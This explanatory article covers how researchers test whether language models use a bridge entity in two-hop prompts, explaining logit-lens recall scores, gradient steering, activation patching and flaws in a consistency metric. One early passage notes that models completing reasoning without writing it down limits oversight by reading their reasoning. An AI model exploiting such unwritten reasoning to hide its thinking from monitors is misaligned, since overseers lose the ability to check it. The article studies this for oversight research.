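# Steering a language model's recall of the bridge entity in two-hop prompts, and what happens to the answer

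## Two-hop prompts and the question of use

A two-hop prompt is an unfinished sentence that takes two facts to complete. The first fact identifies someone or something that the sentence does not name. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the singer is Stevie Wonder and his mother is Lula, so the right continuation is "Lula". Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unnamed link between the two facts, and the phrase that picks him out, "the singer of 'Superstition'", is the descriptive mention. Replacing that phrase with his name gives a one-hop prompt, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", which has the same answer and needs only one fact.

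Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used this sentence to study how a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, arrives at such an answer. They pushed the model's internal state towards "Stevie Wonder" and checked whether its answer moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him. It did in roughly 60 percent of cases, against the 50 percent expected by chance.

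A model can arrive at Lula in at least two ways. Yang and colleagues write each fact as a triplet, (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) and (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula), and the prompt asks for mother(singer(Superstition)). The model can work out the inner expression and feed the result to the outer one, which is called latent reasoning when it doesn't write out the intermediate step. Or it may have learned a direct link from "Superstition" to Lula, perhaps from a biography that mentions both on one page, in which case it can answer without identifying the singer.

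The output looks the same either way, but the two methods differ in how easily the model can be edited and how much it has to store. Suppose an engineer edits the model so that it gives a different name for Stevie Wonder's mother. If the model combines facts, its answer to the question about the singer of "Superstition" changes too. If it stores that answer separately, it still gives the old name, and the engineer would have to find and edit every such composite fact. For a singer with 200 songs and five biographical facts, a model that combines facts needs 205 links, while one that stores every composite answer needs 1,000 for the songs alone.

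Two-hop recall also matters for the oversight of AI systems. Developers can monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* points out that this works only to the extent that models need to write their reasoning down. Some models can now complete short chains of reasoning without doing so. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a test from January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-hop questions without first writing out any reasoning. These included questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The score shows that the model can produce the answers, but not how it does so internally.

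### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which modifies the vector at every position. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. Yang and colleagues used three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively.

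In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a position take in information from earlier positions but not later ones. So the position where "the singer of 'Superstition'" ends can draw on "singer" and the title, and its hidden state may come to contain information about Stevie Wonder. The model computes its answer at the last position, the word "is". The information in the earlier hidden state can affect that answer only if a later position takes it in through attention in a later layer.

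After the final layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, which make up the output distribution. "Lula" gets some of the probability, as do other names and many words that are not names.

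The logit lens applies this last step early. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, after noticing that hidden states from the middle of GPT-2 often gave sensible guesses at the next word when treated as if they were final. For a hidden state $x^l$ after layer $l$, and the output matrix $W_U$, the lens computes

$$p^l = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U)$$

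where LayerNorm is the rescaling. If a middle layer at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" gives the token "Stevie" a high probability, the bridge entity is decodable there. Yang and colleagues built their measure of recall on this number.

The logit lens misses some information, as nostalgebraist warned from the start. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, on a sample text run through GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, while a version with extra training for each layer did. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) preferred Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into an unrelated prompt and has the model generate a description of it. With this method they found bridge entities in early layers where the logit lens did not rank them among the top tokens. A low reading from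 the lens is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

### Three claims about the bridge entity

Say that a researcher finds "Stevie" in a hidden state. It is tempting to conclude that the model worked out who the singer was and then looked up his mother. Three separate claims are in play here:

- The bridge entity is decodable: some method can read it off a hidden state.
- The bridge entity is dispensable: the model would answer as it does without it.
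- The model uses the bridge entity to reach the answer.

Imagine three models that all complete the prompt with "Lula" and all show "Stevie" clearly under the logit lens.

| How the model reaches "Lula" | Decodable? | Dispensable? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines the two facts, with no other route | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follows a memorised link from song to mother | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does both at once | Yes | Yes, or nearly | Yes |

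Decoding the bridge entity is misleading when the model answers from a memorised link. The hidden state at the end of the descriptive mention also helps predict the next word. The sentence could have continued "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder, is", so a model trained on a lot of music journalism may encode the name there even if later layers don't use it to find his mother. Biran and colleagues screened for direct links by deleting the first relation from the prompt. If a model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono, it could get from the song to her without being asked about the performer, so they dropped the prompt.

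Their results on the remaining prompts show that a model can hold the bridge entity and still fail to reach the answer. They compared prompts that a model answered correctly with prompts where it failed although it could answer each of the two one-hop questions separately. In LLaMA-2 13B, Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 49 percent of the successes and 48 percent of the failures, while the final answer was decodable at the last position in 71 percent of the successes and 33 percent of the failures. The bridge entity results varied by model. In LLaMA-2 7B it was recovered in 56 percent of successes and 41 percent of failures, and in Pythia 6.9B slightly more often in the failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also interprets this line of work as showing that the higher layers often do not use a bridge entity that the model has correctly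 retrieved.

The gap between decoding and use also appears outside two-hop prompts. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the hidden states at the positions showing the objects, but changing those states no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, changing the hidden states at the same positions flipped the prediction, even though the count was hard to decode from them.

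### Why the test has to be an intervention

A bridge entity that the model uses can look identical from outside to one it doesn't use. The way to tell them apart is to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends this as the usual way to connect information found inside a network with its behaviour.

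The standard tool is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state or some other internal value while the model runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the present example, we would run the model on "The mother of the singer of 'Thriller' is" and save the hidden state at the end of the descriptive mention after, say, layer 15. We would then run the model on the "Superstition" prompt, overwrite the hidden state at the matching place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. If the answer shifts from Lula towards Katherine, Michael Jackson's mother, then that hidden state contains something the answer depends on.

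A change in the answer after the swap does not show that the model used the singer. The saved hidden state also carries the song, and a model with a memorised link from "Thriller" to Katherine might respond in the same way. A patch tests everything that differs between the two prompts at that place, so testing the bridge entity requires a narrower change. Yang and colleagues computed the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the probability of "Stevie" fastest, then tested how a step in that direction affects the answer. This is a narrower change than a patch, but it may still alter more than the bridge entity.

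Removing the bridge entity instead of adding to it would face the problem in the bottom row of the table. If two routes can each produce the answer, removing one leaves the answer unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate. They also describe backup components, which do little in normal operation but take over when another part fails. In one study, these compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. The answer can therefore survive the removal even if the model was using the bridge entity. Adding information can instead miss a component that works only together with another one.

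Yang and colleagues expected a model's prediction to draw on several routes at once, from shallow word association to something closer to inference. They aimed to detect a route through the bridge entity even when it was not the main influence on the output.

### The TwoHopFact dataset

To run the test on many prompts, Yang and colleagues built TwoHopFact, which contains 45,595 pairs of a two-hop prompt and its one-hop counterpart. The facts come from Wikidata, Wikipedia's public sister database. The pairs fall into 52 fact composition types, each made up of prompts that share the same two relations. The running example belongs to the type "mother of song's singer", which has 533 prompts.

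For each type, the team wrote one database query by hand. Where facts change over time, such as who runs a company, they used the facts as of 1 January 2022, to suit the period of LLaMA-2's training. They then turned the facts into sentences with two templates. The first, "the author of the novel ...", makes the descriptive mention, and the second, "... was born in the city of", makes the question. Together they give "The author of the novel Ubik was born in the city of", with Philip K. Dick as bridge entity and Chicago as answer. The one-hop prompt is "Philip K. Dick was born in the city of". The same method produces a prompt about the director of the movie whose main character is Dominick Cobb, where the bridge entity is *Inception* and the answer is Christopher Nolan. Each relation has a single template, so the two prompts of a pair differ only in how they refer to the bridge entity, but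 the dataset provides little information about other ways of phrasing the same question.

The types range in size from 31 prompts about the spouses of chief executives to 3,761 about the countries where video game developers have their headquarters. Yang and colleagues call the distribution relatively balanced and put the largest type at 7.41 percent of prompts, though one type makes up 8.25 percent by the counts in their own table. The types that involve a novel's author or a video game's developer make up half of all prompts, so they strongly influence any average over TwoHopFact.

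Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata introduces noise and that it is hard to ensure each question has only one answer, or one that is clearly the best known. Their sample prompts show other problems. "The university founded by John Wilson" relies on a name that many people share. "The president of Somalia was born in the country of" contains its own answer, so a model could complete it by copying. "The CEO of X was born in the country of" has Parag Agrawal as its bridge entity, but he was chief executive in January 2022, when the company was still called Twitter. That prompt also identifies the company by only a single letter.

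A wrong mother or birthplace in Wikidata does not affect the calculation, because the experiment compares the model's answer to the two-hop prompt with its own answer to the one-hop prompt. A wrong bridge entity does affect it, because the researchers push the hidden state towards that entity's name and also use the entity to choose the one-hop prompt for the comparison.

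## Internal recall and how it is steered

Yang and colleagues needed a number for how strongly a hidden state points to the bridge entity, and a way to raise that number. They took both from the logit lens. The recall score, which they call EntRec, is the log probability that the lens gives to the first token of the entity's name at the end of the descriptive mention:

$$\mathrm{EntRec}^l(e_2) = \log\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U\big)_t$$

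In the running example, $e_2$ is Stevie Wonder, $t$ is the token "Stevie", and $x^l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$ at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'". A probability of 10 percent gives a score of −2.3, and a probability of 1 percent gives −4.6. Yang and colleagues set no threshold for recall and only compare scores. They found, for instance, that in about 70 percent of cases the score at later layers is higher when the mention describes the bridge entity than when it describes something else.

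### The choices behind the score

The last token of the mention is the first position that can draw on the whole phrase. Earlier research also found that models often gather information about a subject at its last token. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) qualifies this finding, reporting that models do not in general store a whole name in the hidden state of its last token. Recovering "France" from its single token is much easier than recovering "Mandelbrot" from its final piece, "t". That study examined names rather than descriptions, but some of the information about the singer may also be at positions that the recall score does not cover.

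The score uses only the first token because a hidden state gives probabilities for one next token at a time. Scoring "Wonder" as well would require adding "Stevie" to the prompt, which is supposed to leave out the name.

The model applies the final normalisation before computing its output, so including it makes the score at the last layer correspond to the model's probability of writing "Stevie" next. Yang and colleagues left out the bias term, a fixed amount that some models add to each token's logit. The bias often reflects how common a token is, and they did not want a name to score higher just for being common.

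### The gradient and the steering step

The direction that raises the recall score fastest is its gradient. Write $n$ for the normalised hidden state and $w_v$ for the output vector of token $v$, which is its column in $W_U$. The logit of $v$ is $n \cdot w_v$, so the score is

$$\log p_t = n \cdot w_t - \log \sum_v e^{\,n \cdot w_v}$$

The first term grows fastest when $n$ moves along $w_t$, the output vector of "Stevie". The gradient of the second term is the average of all tokens' output vectors, each weighted by its current probability. Subtracting one from the other gives

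$$\nabla_n \log p_t = w_t - \sum_v p_v\, w_v$$

The same expression with the opposite sign is used to train language models, and *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives it in that form. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the output vector of the target token dominates the sum.

Suppose the lens gives "Michael" 50 percent, "the" 30 percent and "Stevie" 20 percent. The gradient is 0.8 times the vector for "Stevie", minus 0.5 times the vector for "Michael", minus 0.3 times the vector for "the". A step in this direction makes "Stevie" more likely partly by making "Michael" less likely. If the model's answer then moves towards Lula, some of the movement may come from suppressing Michael Jackson rather than from adding Stevie Wonder.

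The hidden state itself is $x^l$, not $n$, so the full gradient also includes the derivative of the normalisation, a matrix $J$:

$$\nabla_{x^l}\mathrm{EntRec}^l = J^\top \Big(w_t - \sum_v p_v\, w_v\Big)$$

Normalisation removes the length of the hidden state $x^l$, so making $x^l$ longer does not change the score. The gradient therefore has no component along $x^l$, and a small step along the gradient changes the hidden state's direction with almost no effect on its length.

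Recall steering adds a multiple of this gradient to the hidden state, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the step:

$$\hat{x}^l(\alpha) = x^l + \alpha\,\nabla_{x^l}\mathrm{EntRec}^l$$

Yang and colleagues apply this step by activation patching at one layer and one position, leaving the prompt unchanged. A small positive $\alpha$ always raises the recall score, by construction. The effect on the answer is an open question, because the gradient comes from the lens, which skips the layers between the patched layer and the output, and those layers may not use this direction.

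### Three hard cases

The recall score can't distinguish bridge entities whose names share a first token. TwoHopFact includes prompts about the university founded by John Wilson, where the bridge entity is the University of Mumbai, and the one founded by Joseph Chamberlain, where it is the University of Birmingham. For any given hidden state, the formula gives both universities the same score and the same gradient, so steering towards the University of Mumbai is steering towards the token "University". Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Order Problem*, note the same ambiguity in their own logit lens readings. The score is even less informative for the novel with Shere Khan as its main character, because the bridge entity is *The Jungle Book* and the score measures how strongly the hidden state favours the token "The".

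Steering can also fail when it uses only the first token of an entity's name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, includes a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from Russian to German, but swapping the vectors for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not.

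A second difficulty arises when a model has identified the entity but is not about to name it. After "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", the natural next word is "is". The last layers have to produce that word, so "Stevie" may score low there even if the model worked out the singer earlier. In a similar case from the Claude study, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Their variant of the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, showed "orange" as the top token across a range of layers, but in the final layers it showed the next token of the sentence.

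A high score can mislead too, because it may reflect only the word that comes next. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied models that wrote out their reasoning about puzzles with several candidate answers in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from hidden states, on the states just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate. The probe for the upcoming candidate was 97 percent accurate, compared with 23 percent for guessing. The probe for the model's final answer was 22 percent accurate, compared with 19 percent for guessing. This isn't a general rule, because the final answer was the easier of the two to read with another model, task and type of probe.

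The third hard case is the early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the lens has a systematic error of around 4 to 5 bits for most layers, and that the organisation of hidden states differs more as the distance between layers grows. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the lens's top guesses in early layers are mostly tokens outside the thousand most frequent, and are hard to trust. This affects both parts of the gradient. The weights $p_v$ come from the lens, so a step at an early layer may push away from largely arbitrary tokens. The vector for "Stevie" belongs to the final layer, and an early layer may represent the singer in a different direction.

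Yang and colleagues argue that the logit lens's known faults barely affect their analysis, because they were studying the model's internal dynamics, not trying to get accurate predictions from early layers. That is a fair reply to a complaint about accuracy, but they also take their steering direction from the lens, and a poor direction can make a layer seem not to use the bridge entity. This is less of a concern in layers where the lens works well, because *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the plain logit lens, despite its mismatch with earlier layers, strongly predicts where steering is effective.

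### Checking the score by asking for the name

Yang and colleagues tested their recall score by adding a comma after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", where the singer's name would be a natural continuation. If the score measures something like recall, raising it at the end of the singer's description should make the model more likely to write "Stevie" after the comma.

They ran this check on LLaMA-2 7B, one layer at a time, and counted how often steering raised the probability of the name's first token. Steering raised it more often than chance in most of the middle and late layers. They left out mentions ending in certain punctuation, such as a question mark followed by a quotation mark, because adding a comma there changes how the model splits the text into tokens.

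The comma makes the test informative, because steering at the last layer raises the probability of "Stevie" as the next token by definition. Here the next token is the comma, and the name can only come after it, so the change has to reach a later position through attention. The result shows that recall steering can make the model more likely to name the bridge entity one token later.

The test doesn't show that the model can use the entity to look up a second fact. A model could pass by copying the token "Stevie" forward, without drawing on anything it has stored about Stevie Wonder. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found that models can name an entity but still fail to use it. Shi gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters extra training on invented facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models stated the new facts correctly 97 to 100 percent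 of the time. On questions that needed the new fact as a first step, such as who is head of state of that person's country, they were right only about 30 percent of the time. In a quarter to a half of their errors, they named the country itself.

Shi then tried adding to the training in two ways. The first rewarded the model for giving the new entity's token a high logit lens probability at the end of the descriptive phrase, which is close to training it for a high recall score. Accuracy on the two-step questions stayed at 26 to 30 percent. The second trained the hidden state at that position to match the original model's hidden state after reading the entity's name, and accuracy rose to between 62 and 71 percent. These facts were newly taught, and training changes a model more permanently than steering does, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the Stevie Wonder example. But it does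 make it risky to assume that a higher recall score means a better input for looking up the second fact.

### Other ways to change a hidden state

Researchers use several interventions that resemble recall steering but test different things.

| Intervention | What replaces the hidden state $x$ | What differs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recall steering | $x + \alpha\,\nabla\mathrm{EntRec}(x)$ | More of the entity's first token, less of the tokens the lens currently ranks highly |
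| Adding a fixed vector | $x + \alpha v$ | More of whatever $v$ stands for, in the same direction for every prompt |
| Swapping concepts | $x$ with the amounts of two concepts exchanged | Those two concepts only |
| Replacing the whole state | A hidden state saved from another prompt or position | Everything the hidden state contains |

A fixed vector applies the same push whether the model is currently closer to recalling Michael Jackson or has already recalled Stevie Wonder. Recall steering recomputes its direction for each prompt and layer. Both methods assume that a direction that works for reading information out of a hidden state also works for writing it in. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tests this assumption with fixed vectors taken from probes, and reports cases where even stronger pushes along the reading direction had no effect.

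Replacing the whole state avoids the assumption, because the saved state comes from the model itself. Shi took the retrained models that failed the two-step questions and replaced the hidden state at the end of the descriptive phrase with the one the original model produces when it reads the entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B this raised accuracy from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent, while inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. Like any patch of a whole state, this method cannot isolate what the later layers used.

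### Why a null result needs a positive control

Suppose steering recall at some layer moves the answer towards Lula in only half of the prompts, the rate expected by chance. The later layers may not use the bridge entity, or the steering may have failed to supply it in a form they can use. Researchers can tell these apart with a positive control, which applies the same intervention in a place where it ought to work. If it fails there too, its failure elsewhere is little evidence that the later layers don't use the bridge entity.

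Han and colleagues ran into this problem with a method close to recall steering. They changed hidden states at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B along the gradient of a probe's preference for a chosen candidate, with a step 0.4 times the length of the hidden state. As a control, they steered towards a different candidate at the slot where the model writes its answer. None of the 400 answers changed, although the same intervention at other positions changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. They had decided beforehand that the steering had to pass this control. Since it failed, they ruled the experiment uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion in either direction.

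Han and colleagues then replaced the whole hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70 percent of the time, versus 9 percent when the replacement came from a random position. So layer 20 did contain something that controlled the next name. They did not compare the two methods, because the steering had failed its check. They also note that the swap's success is unsurprising, since a full state taken from just before a name must contain what the model needs to write it.

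The same problem affects experiments that remove information. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers labelled features inside small language models by the token each was most associated with, then deleted each feature to see whether this specifically affected predictions of that token. Deletion supported 45 percent of the labels, against 0.5 percent for comparison features. The other 55 percent of labels may be wrong, or the test may be too insensitive to confirm them, and only a positive control can help decide which. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes that a negative result in such cases supports only the verdict "not established", and only for the intervention, place, strength and outcome tested.

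For recall steering, the comma test can serve as a partial positive control. It shows that steering in most middle and late layers of LLaMA-2 7B can influence a later prediction, so a null result in those layers is some evidence of no effect. Where steering fails the comma test, a null result provides almost none. Yang and colleagues report the test only for the 7B model, so the 13B and 70B models lack this control. The test also measures whether the model names the bridge entity, while the main experiment concerns whether the model uses it to answer. A closer control would take prompts and layers where replacing the whole hidden state changes the answer to match the new entity, and check that recall steering moves the answer the same way.

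## Answer consistency and what the score rewards

Yang and colleagues test whether steering recall affects the answer by comparing the output distributions for the two-hop and one-hop prompts. Their consistency score, CnstScore, measures how similar the two distributions are.

The score is built from cross-entropies. Call the negative logarithm of a token's probability its surprise. A token with a probability of 60 percent has a surprise of 0.5, and one with a probability of 10 percent has a surprise of 2.3. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. A cross-entropy is the average surprise when one distribution supplies the probabilities and another determines how often each token turns up. Write $P_2$ for the two-hop distribution and $P_1$ for the one-hop distribution. The score averages the cross-entropies in both directions and puts a minus sign in front, so that higher means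 more alike:

$$\mathrm{CnstScore} = \tfrac12 \sum_v P_1(v)\log P_2(v) \;+\; \tfrac12 \sum_v P_2(v)\log P_1(v)$$

The sums run over the whole vocabulary. The highest possible score is 0, which the model reaches only if it puts all its probability on the same token for both prompts. Steering acts only on the two-hop prompt, so $P_1$ stays fixed while $P_2$ changes.

### What consistency leaves out

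Suppose a model has learned the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother and completes both prompts with "Mary". Both answers are wrong, but the consistency score is high. This is the desired result for this experiment, because the model gives the singer of "Superstition" the same mother that it gives Stevie Wonder. Conversely, a model that has memorised a link from the song to Lula may complete the two-hop prompt correctly but the one-hop prompt with "Mary", and its score is then low.

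The score also differs from a count of how often the two prompts share a top answer. If the one-hop prompt gives Lula 51 percent and Mary 49 percent, and the two-hop prompt reverses those numbers, the top answers disagree but the score is almost the same as for a perfect match. Two prompts can also agree on Lula and still score poorly if one of them gives the other names almost no probability.

Researchers often use "consistency" in a different sense, to mean that a model gives the same answer when someone rewords a question. The two prompts here have the same answer only because Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", not because one rewords the other. A model that doesn't know this fact could give the same answer to every rewording of each prompt and still answer the two prompts differently.

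Compositional consistency, which Chen et al. (2024) define in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, is more similar to Yang and colleagues' score. Chen et al. replace an intermediate step with the model's own answer to that step and check whether the final output stays the same. They found poor consistency rates for several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4. The two measures differ when a model gets the singer wrong. If it attributes "Superstition" to Prince, a test of compositional consistency would compare its two-hop answer with its answer about Prince's mother. Yang and colleagues would still compare it with the model's answer about Stevie Wonder's mother, because they take the bridge entity from Wikidata. Their score therefore penalizes errors about the first fact but not the second.

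### Why not simply count correct answers?

Many of the facts in TwoHopFact are obscure. One prompt asks for the father of the chief executive of HarperCollins UK, and few models are likely to have learned that Charles Redmayne's father is Richard Charles Tunstall Redmayne. A model that hasn't learned this will fail both prompts, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it identified the chief executive. Its output distributions for the two prompts can still become more or less alike. Yang and colleagues give this as their main reason for not using accuracy or the probability of the correct answer.

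They also wanted to avoid noise from deciding what counts as correct. The dataset gives "United States of America" as Stephen King's country of birth, so anyone scoring accuracy has to decide whether "America" or "the US" also counts. The consistency score instead compares the model's two-hop output with its own one-hop output. Because the score uses every probability, it also detects changes far too small to alter the top answer.

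The results were similar for known and unknown facts. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compared 9,734 prompts where the model's one-hop answer was right with the same number where it was wrong. At the best layer, the share of prompts in which steering raised the score differed between the two groups by at most three percentage points in each of the three models.

Accuracy is a more natural measure when models already know the facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes such a test, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent of two-hop questions correctly. But a correct answer may come from a memorised link, a problem that *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) addresses. A high consistency score may also come from a memorised link, so the experiment examines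 how the score changes under steering rather than its level.

### Cross-entropy or divergence

Statisticians usually compare distributions with a divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a cross-entropy minus an entropy. Entropy is the average surprisal of tokens drawn from a distribution, and it measures how spread out the distribution is. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. Yang and colleagues rejected both divergences because each contains an entropy term, which they considered irrelevant to consistency and liable to dominate the score.

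That reasoning has a flaw. The KL divergence does have an entropy term in its formula, but the term is there to cancel the entropy that the cross-entropy already contains. Leaving it out doesn't remove entropy from the measure. Written with divergences, the consistency score is

$$\mathrm{CnstScore} = -\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2)+\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|P_1)\big] - \tfrac12\big[H(P_1)+H(P_2)\big]$$

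where $H$ is entropy. The divergences measure how badly the distributions match. $H(P_1)$ stays the same during steering, but $H(P_2)$ does not. It falls whenever the two-hop distribution sharpens, meaning that it concentrates on fewer tokens, and this alone pushes the score up.

In this example, the vocabulary has three names, and the one-hop prompt gives Lula a probability of 0.6, Mary 0.3 and Katherine 0.1. The table shows the score and the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2)$ for several two-hop distributions.

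| Two-hop probabilities (Lula, Mary, Katherine) | Consistency score | KL divergence | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.898 | 0 | Lula |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.878 | 0.029 | Lula |
| 0.76, 0.20, 0.04 | −0.845 | 0.071 | Lula |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −1.195 | 0.956 | Lula |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | −1.505 | 0.498 | Katherine |

The top row is a perfect match, but the next two rows score higher despite matching less well. In the second row, the entropy of the two-hop distribution drops from 0.898 to 0.802, which adds 0.048 to the score, while the two divergences subtract only 0.028. The third row is close to the best score that any two-hop distribution can reach against this one-hop distribution. Sharpening the two-hop distribution further lowers the score, as the fourth row shows.

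Only one of the two sums in the score, $\sum P_2 \log P_1$, causes the problem. With $P_1$ fixed, it is highest when the two-hop distribution puts all its probability on Lula, the most likely one-hop answer. The other sum, $\sum P_1 \log P_2$, is highest when the two distributions are identical. Yang and colleagues included both sums so that the score would depend less on how spread out either distribution is. For steering, $\sum P_1 \log P_2$ would have been enough, because it differs from $-\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2)$ only by $H(P_1)$, which steering can't change.

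### What sharpening could do to the experiment

The positive-effect share depends only on whether the score rises, so even slight sharpening can count as a success. From the perfect match in the table, moving one percentage point from Mary to Lula raises the score by about 0.003, although any change makes the match worse.

This would matter most if recall steering tended to make the model more certain in general. Pushing a hidden state towards "Stevie" might strengthen the signal that the sentence is about a person, and so take probability away from unlikely continuations, without the model using anything it has stored about Stevie Wonder. The score could then rise in more than half of the prompts. Steering could equally make the model less certain, in which case the same flaw would hide some real effects. The formula doesn't establish either effect, but it does imply that 50 percent is the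 right baseline only if steering unrelated to the bridge entity is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

Becoming more confident in the wrong name doesn't raise the score. In the last row of the table, the model favours Katherine, as it might if it had mistaken the singer for Michael Jackson. If it becomes more confident in that name, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65, the score falls from −1.505 to −1.845. The flaw rewards greater confidence only in tokens that the one-hop prompt also makes likely. These can include ordinary words such as "a" or "not", which could follow either prompt, though many of the dataset's prompts reduce this risk by ending in "is named" or "in the city of".

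The flaw is also smaller when the two distributions start far apart. If the two-hop prompt gives Lula 20 percent and the one-hop prompt gives her 60 percent, moving probability from Katherine to Lula improves both the match and the score. Sharpening toward a token can raise the score without improving the match mainly when the two-hop prompt already gives that token at least as much probability as the one-hop prompt does.

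Entropy also makes scores hard to compare between questions. Two identical distributions of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 score −0.112, while two identical distributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 score −0.898. This doesn't affect the steering test, which compares each prompt only with itself.

### The check with facts in the prompt

Yang and colleagues used LLaMA-2 7B to test the consistency score by writing some of the facts into the prompt. In one group, they stated before the two-hop prompt that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, so the model had to supply only his mother. In another group, they also stated that his mother is Lula, so the model could copy the answer. They compared the output for each version with the output for the plain one-hop prompt.

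The prompts that stated only the singer had the highest average score, followed by those that contained the answer, and then the ordinary two-hop prompt with no facts added. Yang and colleagues had predicted that copying would score lower than recall. They reason that a model can copy "Lula" from the text without using its own answer to the one-hop question, but must use that answer when it is given only the singer's name. They therefore take the result as indirect evidence that the score reflects use of what the model knows about the bridge entity.

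The comparison between the ordinary prompt and the one that names the singer is more useful, because it shows that the score rises when the prompt states the bridge entity. A score that didn't rise in this case would be useless for detecting the effect of a weak internal intervention. But the added sentence also puts "Stevie Wonder" into the text, as in the one-hop prompt, and gives an example of a sentence that ends in a name. A version that named the wrong singer, or stated an unrelated fact in the same form, would show how much of the increase comes from identifying the singer.

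The gap between copying and recall is weaker evidence, because the formula can produce it without any difference in reasoning. When the prompt states that the mother is Lula, the model will probably assign almost all its probability to that answer, as in the fourth row of the table. On the one-hop question alone, it may assign Lula only 60 percent. The score is then −1.195, well below the −0.878 of the milder distribution in the second row, although Lula is the top answer in all of them. If the model's own one-hop answer is Mary, copying "Lula" lowers the score further. In both cases, copying produces a different distribution from the model's unaided one, which is close to Yang and colleagues' explanation. But the score alone can't distinguish a model that used its stored knowledge from one that was about as uncertain as it was on the one-hop question.

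The result is evidence against one version of the sharpening worry, that the score simply rises with certainty. If it did, the prompts that contain the answer should have scored highest. The result does not rule out the moderate sharpening in the second and third rows, the kind that a small steering step might cause.

### Measurements that would tell them apart

The simplest addition would be to report $\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2)$ for the same steering steps. This divergence falls only when the two-hop distribution matches better by that measure, so a step that raised both the divergence and the consistency score would be a case of sharpening.

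The probability of the one-hop top answer shows whether a gain comes from that answer or from other tokens. Sharpening can also raise this probability, so it is most informative when compared with its value on the one-hop prompt. If the one-hop prompt gives Lula 60 percent, a rise from 20 to 25 percent on the two-hop prompt moves her probability closer to that value, while a rise from 60 to 70 percent overshoots it.

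Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on 17,231 prompts where the one-hop answer was right, repeating the steering experiment with the log probability of the true answer in place of the consistency score. The highest positive-effect shares were 60, 62 and 59 percent for the 7B, 13B and 70B models, compared with 64, 65 and 62 percent for the consistency score on the same prompts. Most of the excess over 50 percent therefore remains when only the answer's probability is measured. The drop of three or four points could come from sharpening, from changes among other tokens, or from noise in the choice of correct answer. A sharper distribution can also make a leading answer more probable, so the test reduces the influence of sharpening but does not remove it.

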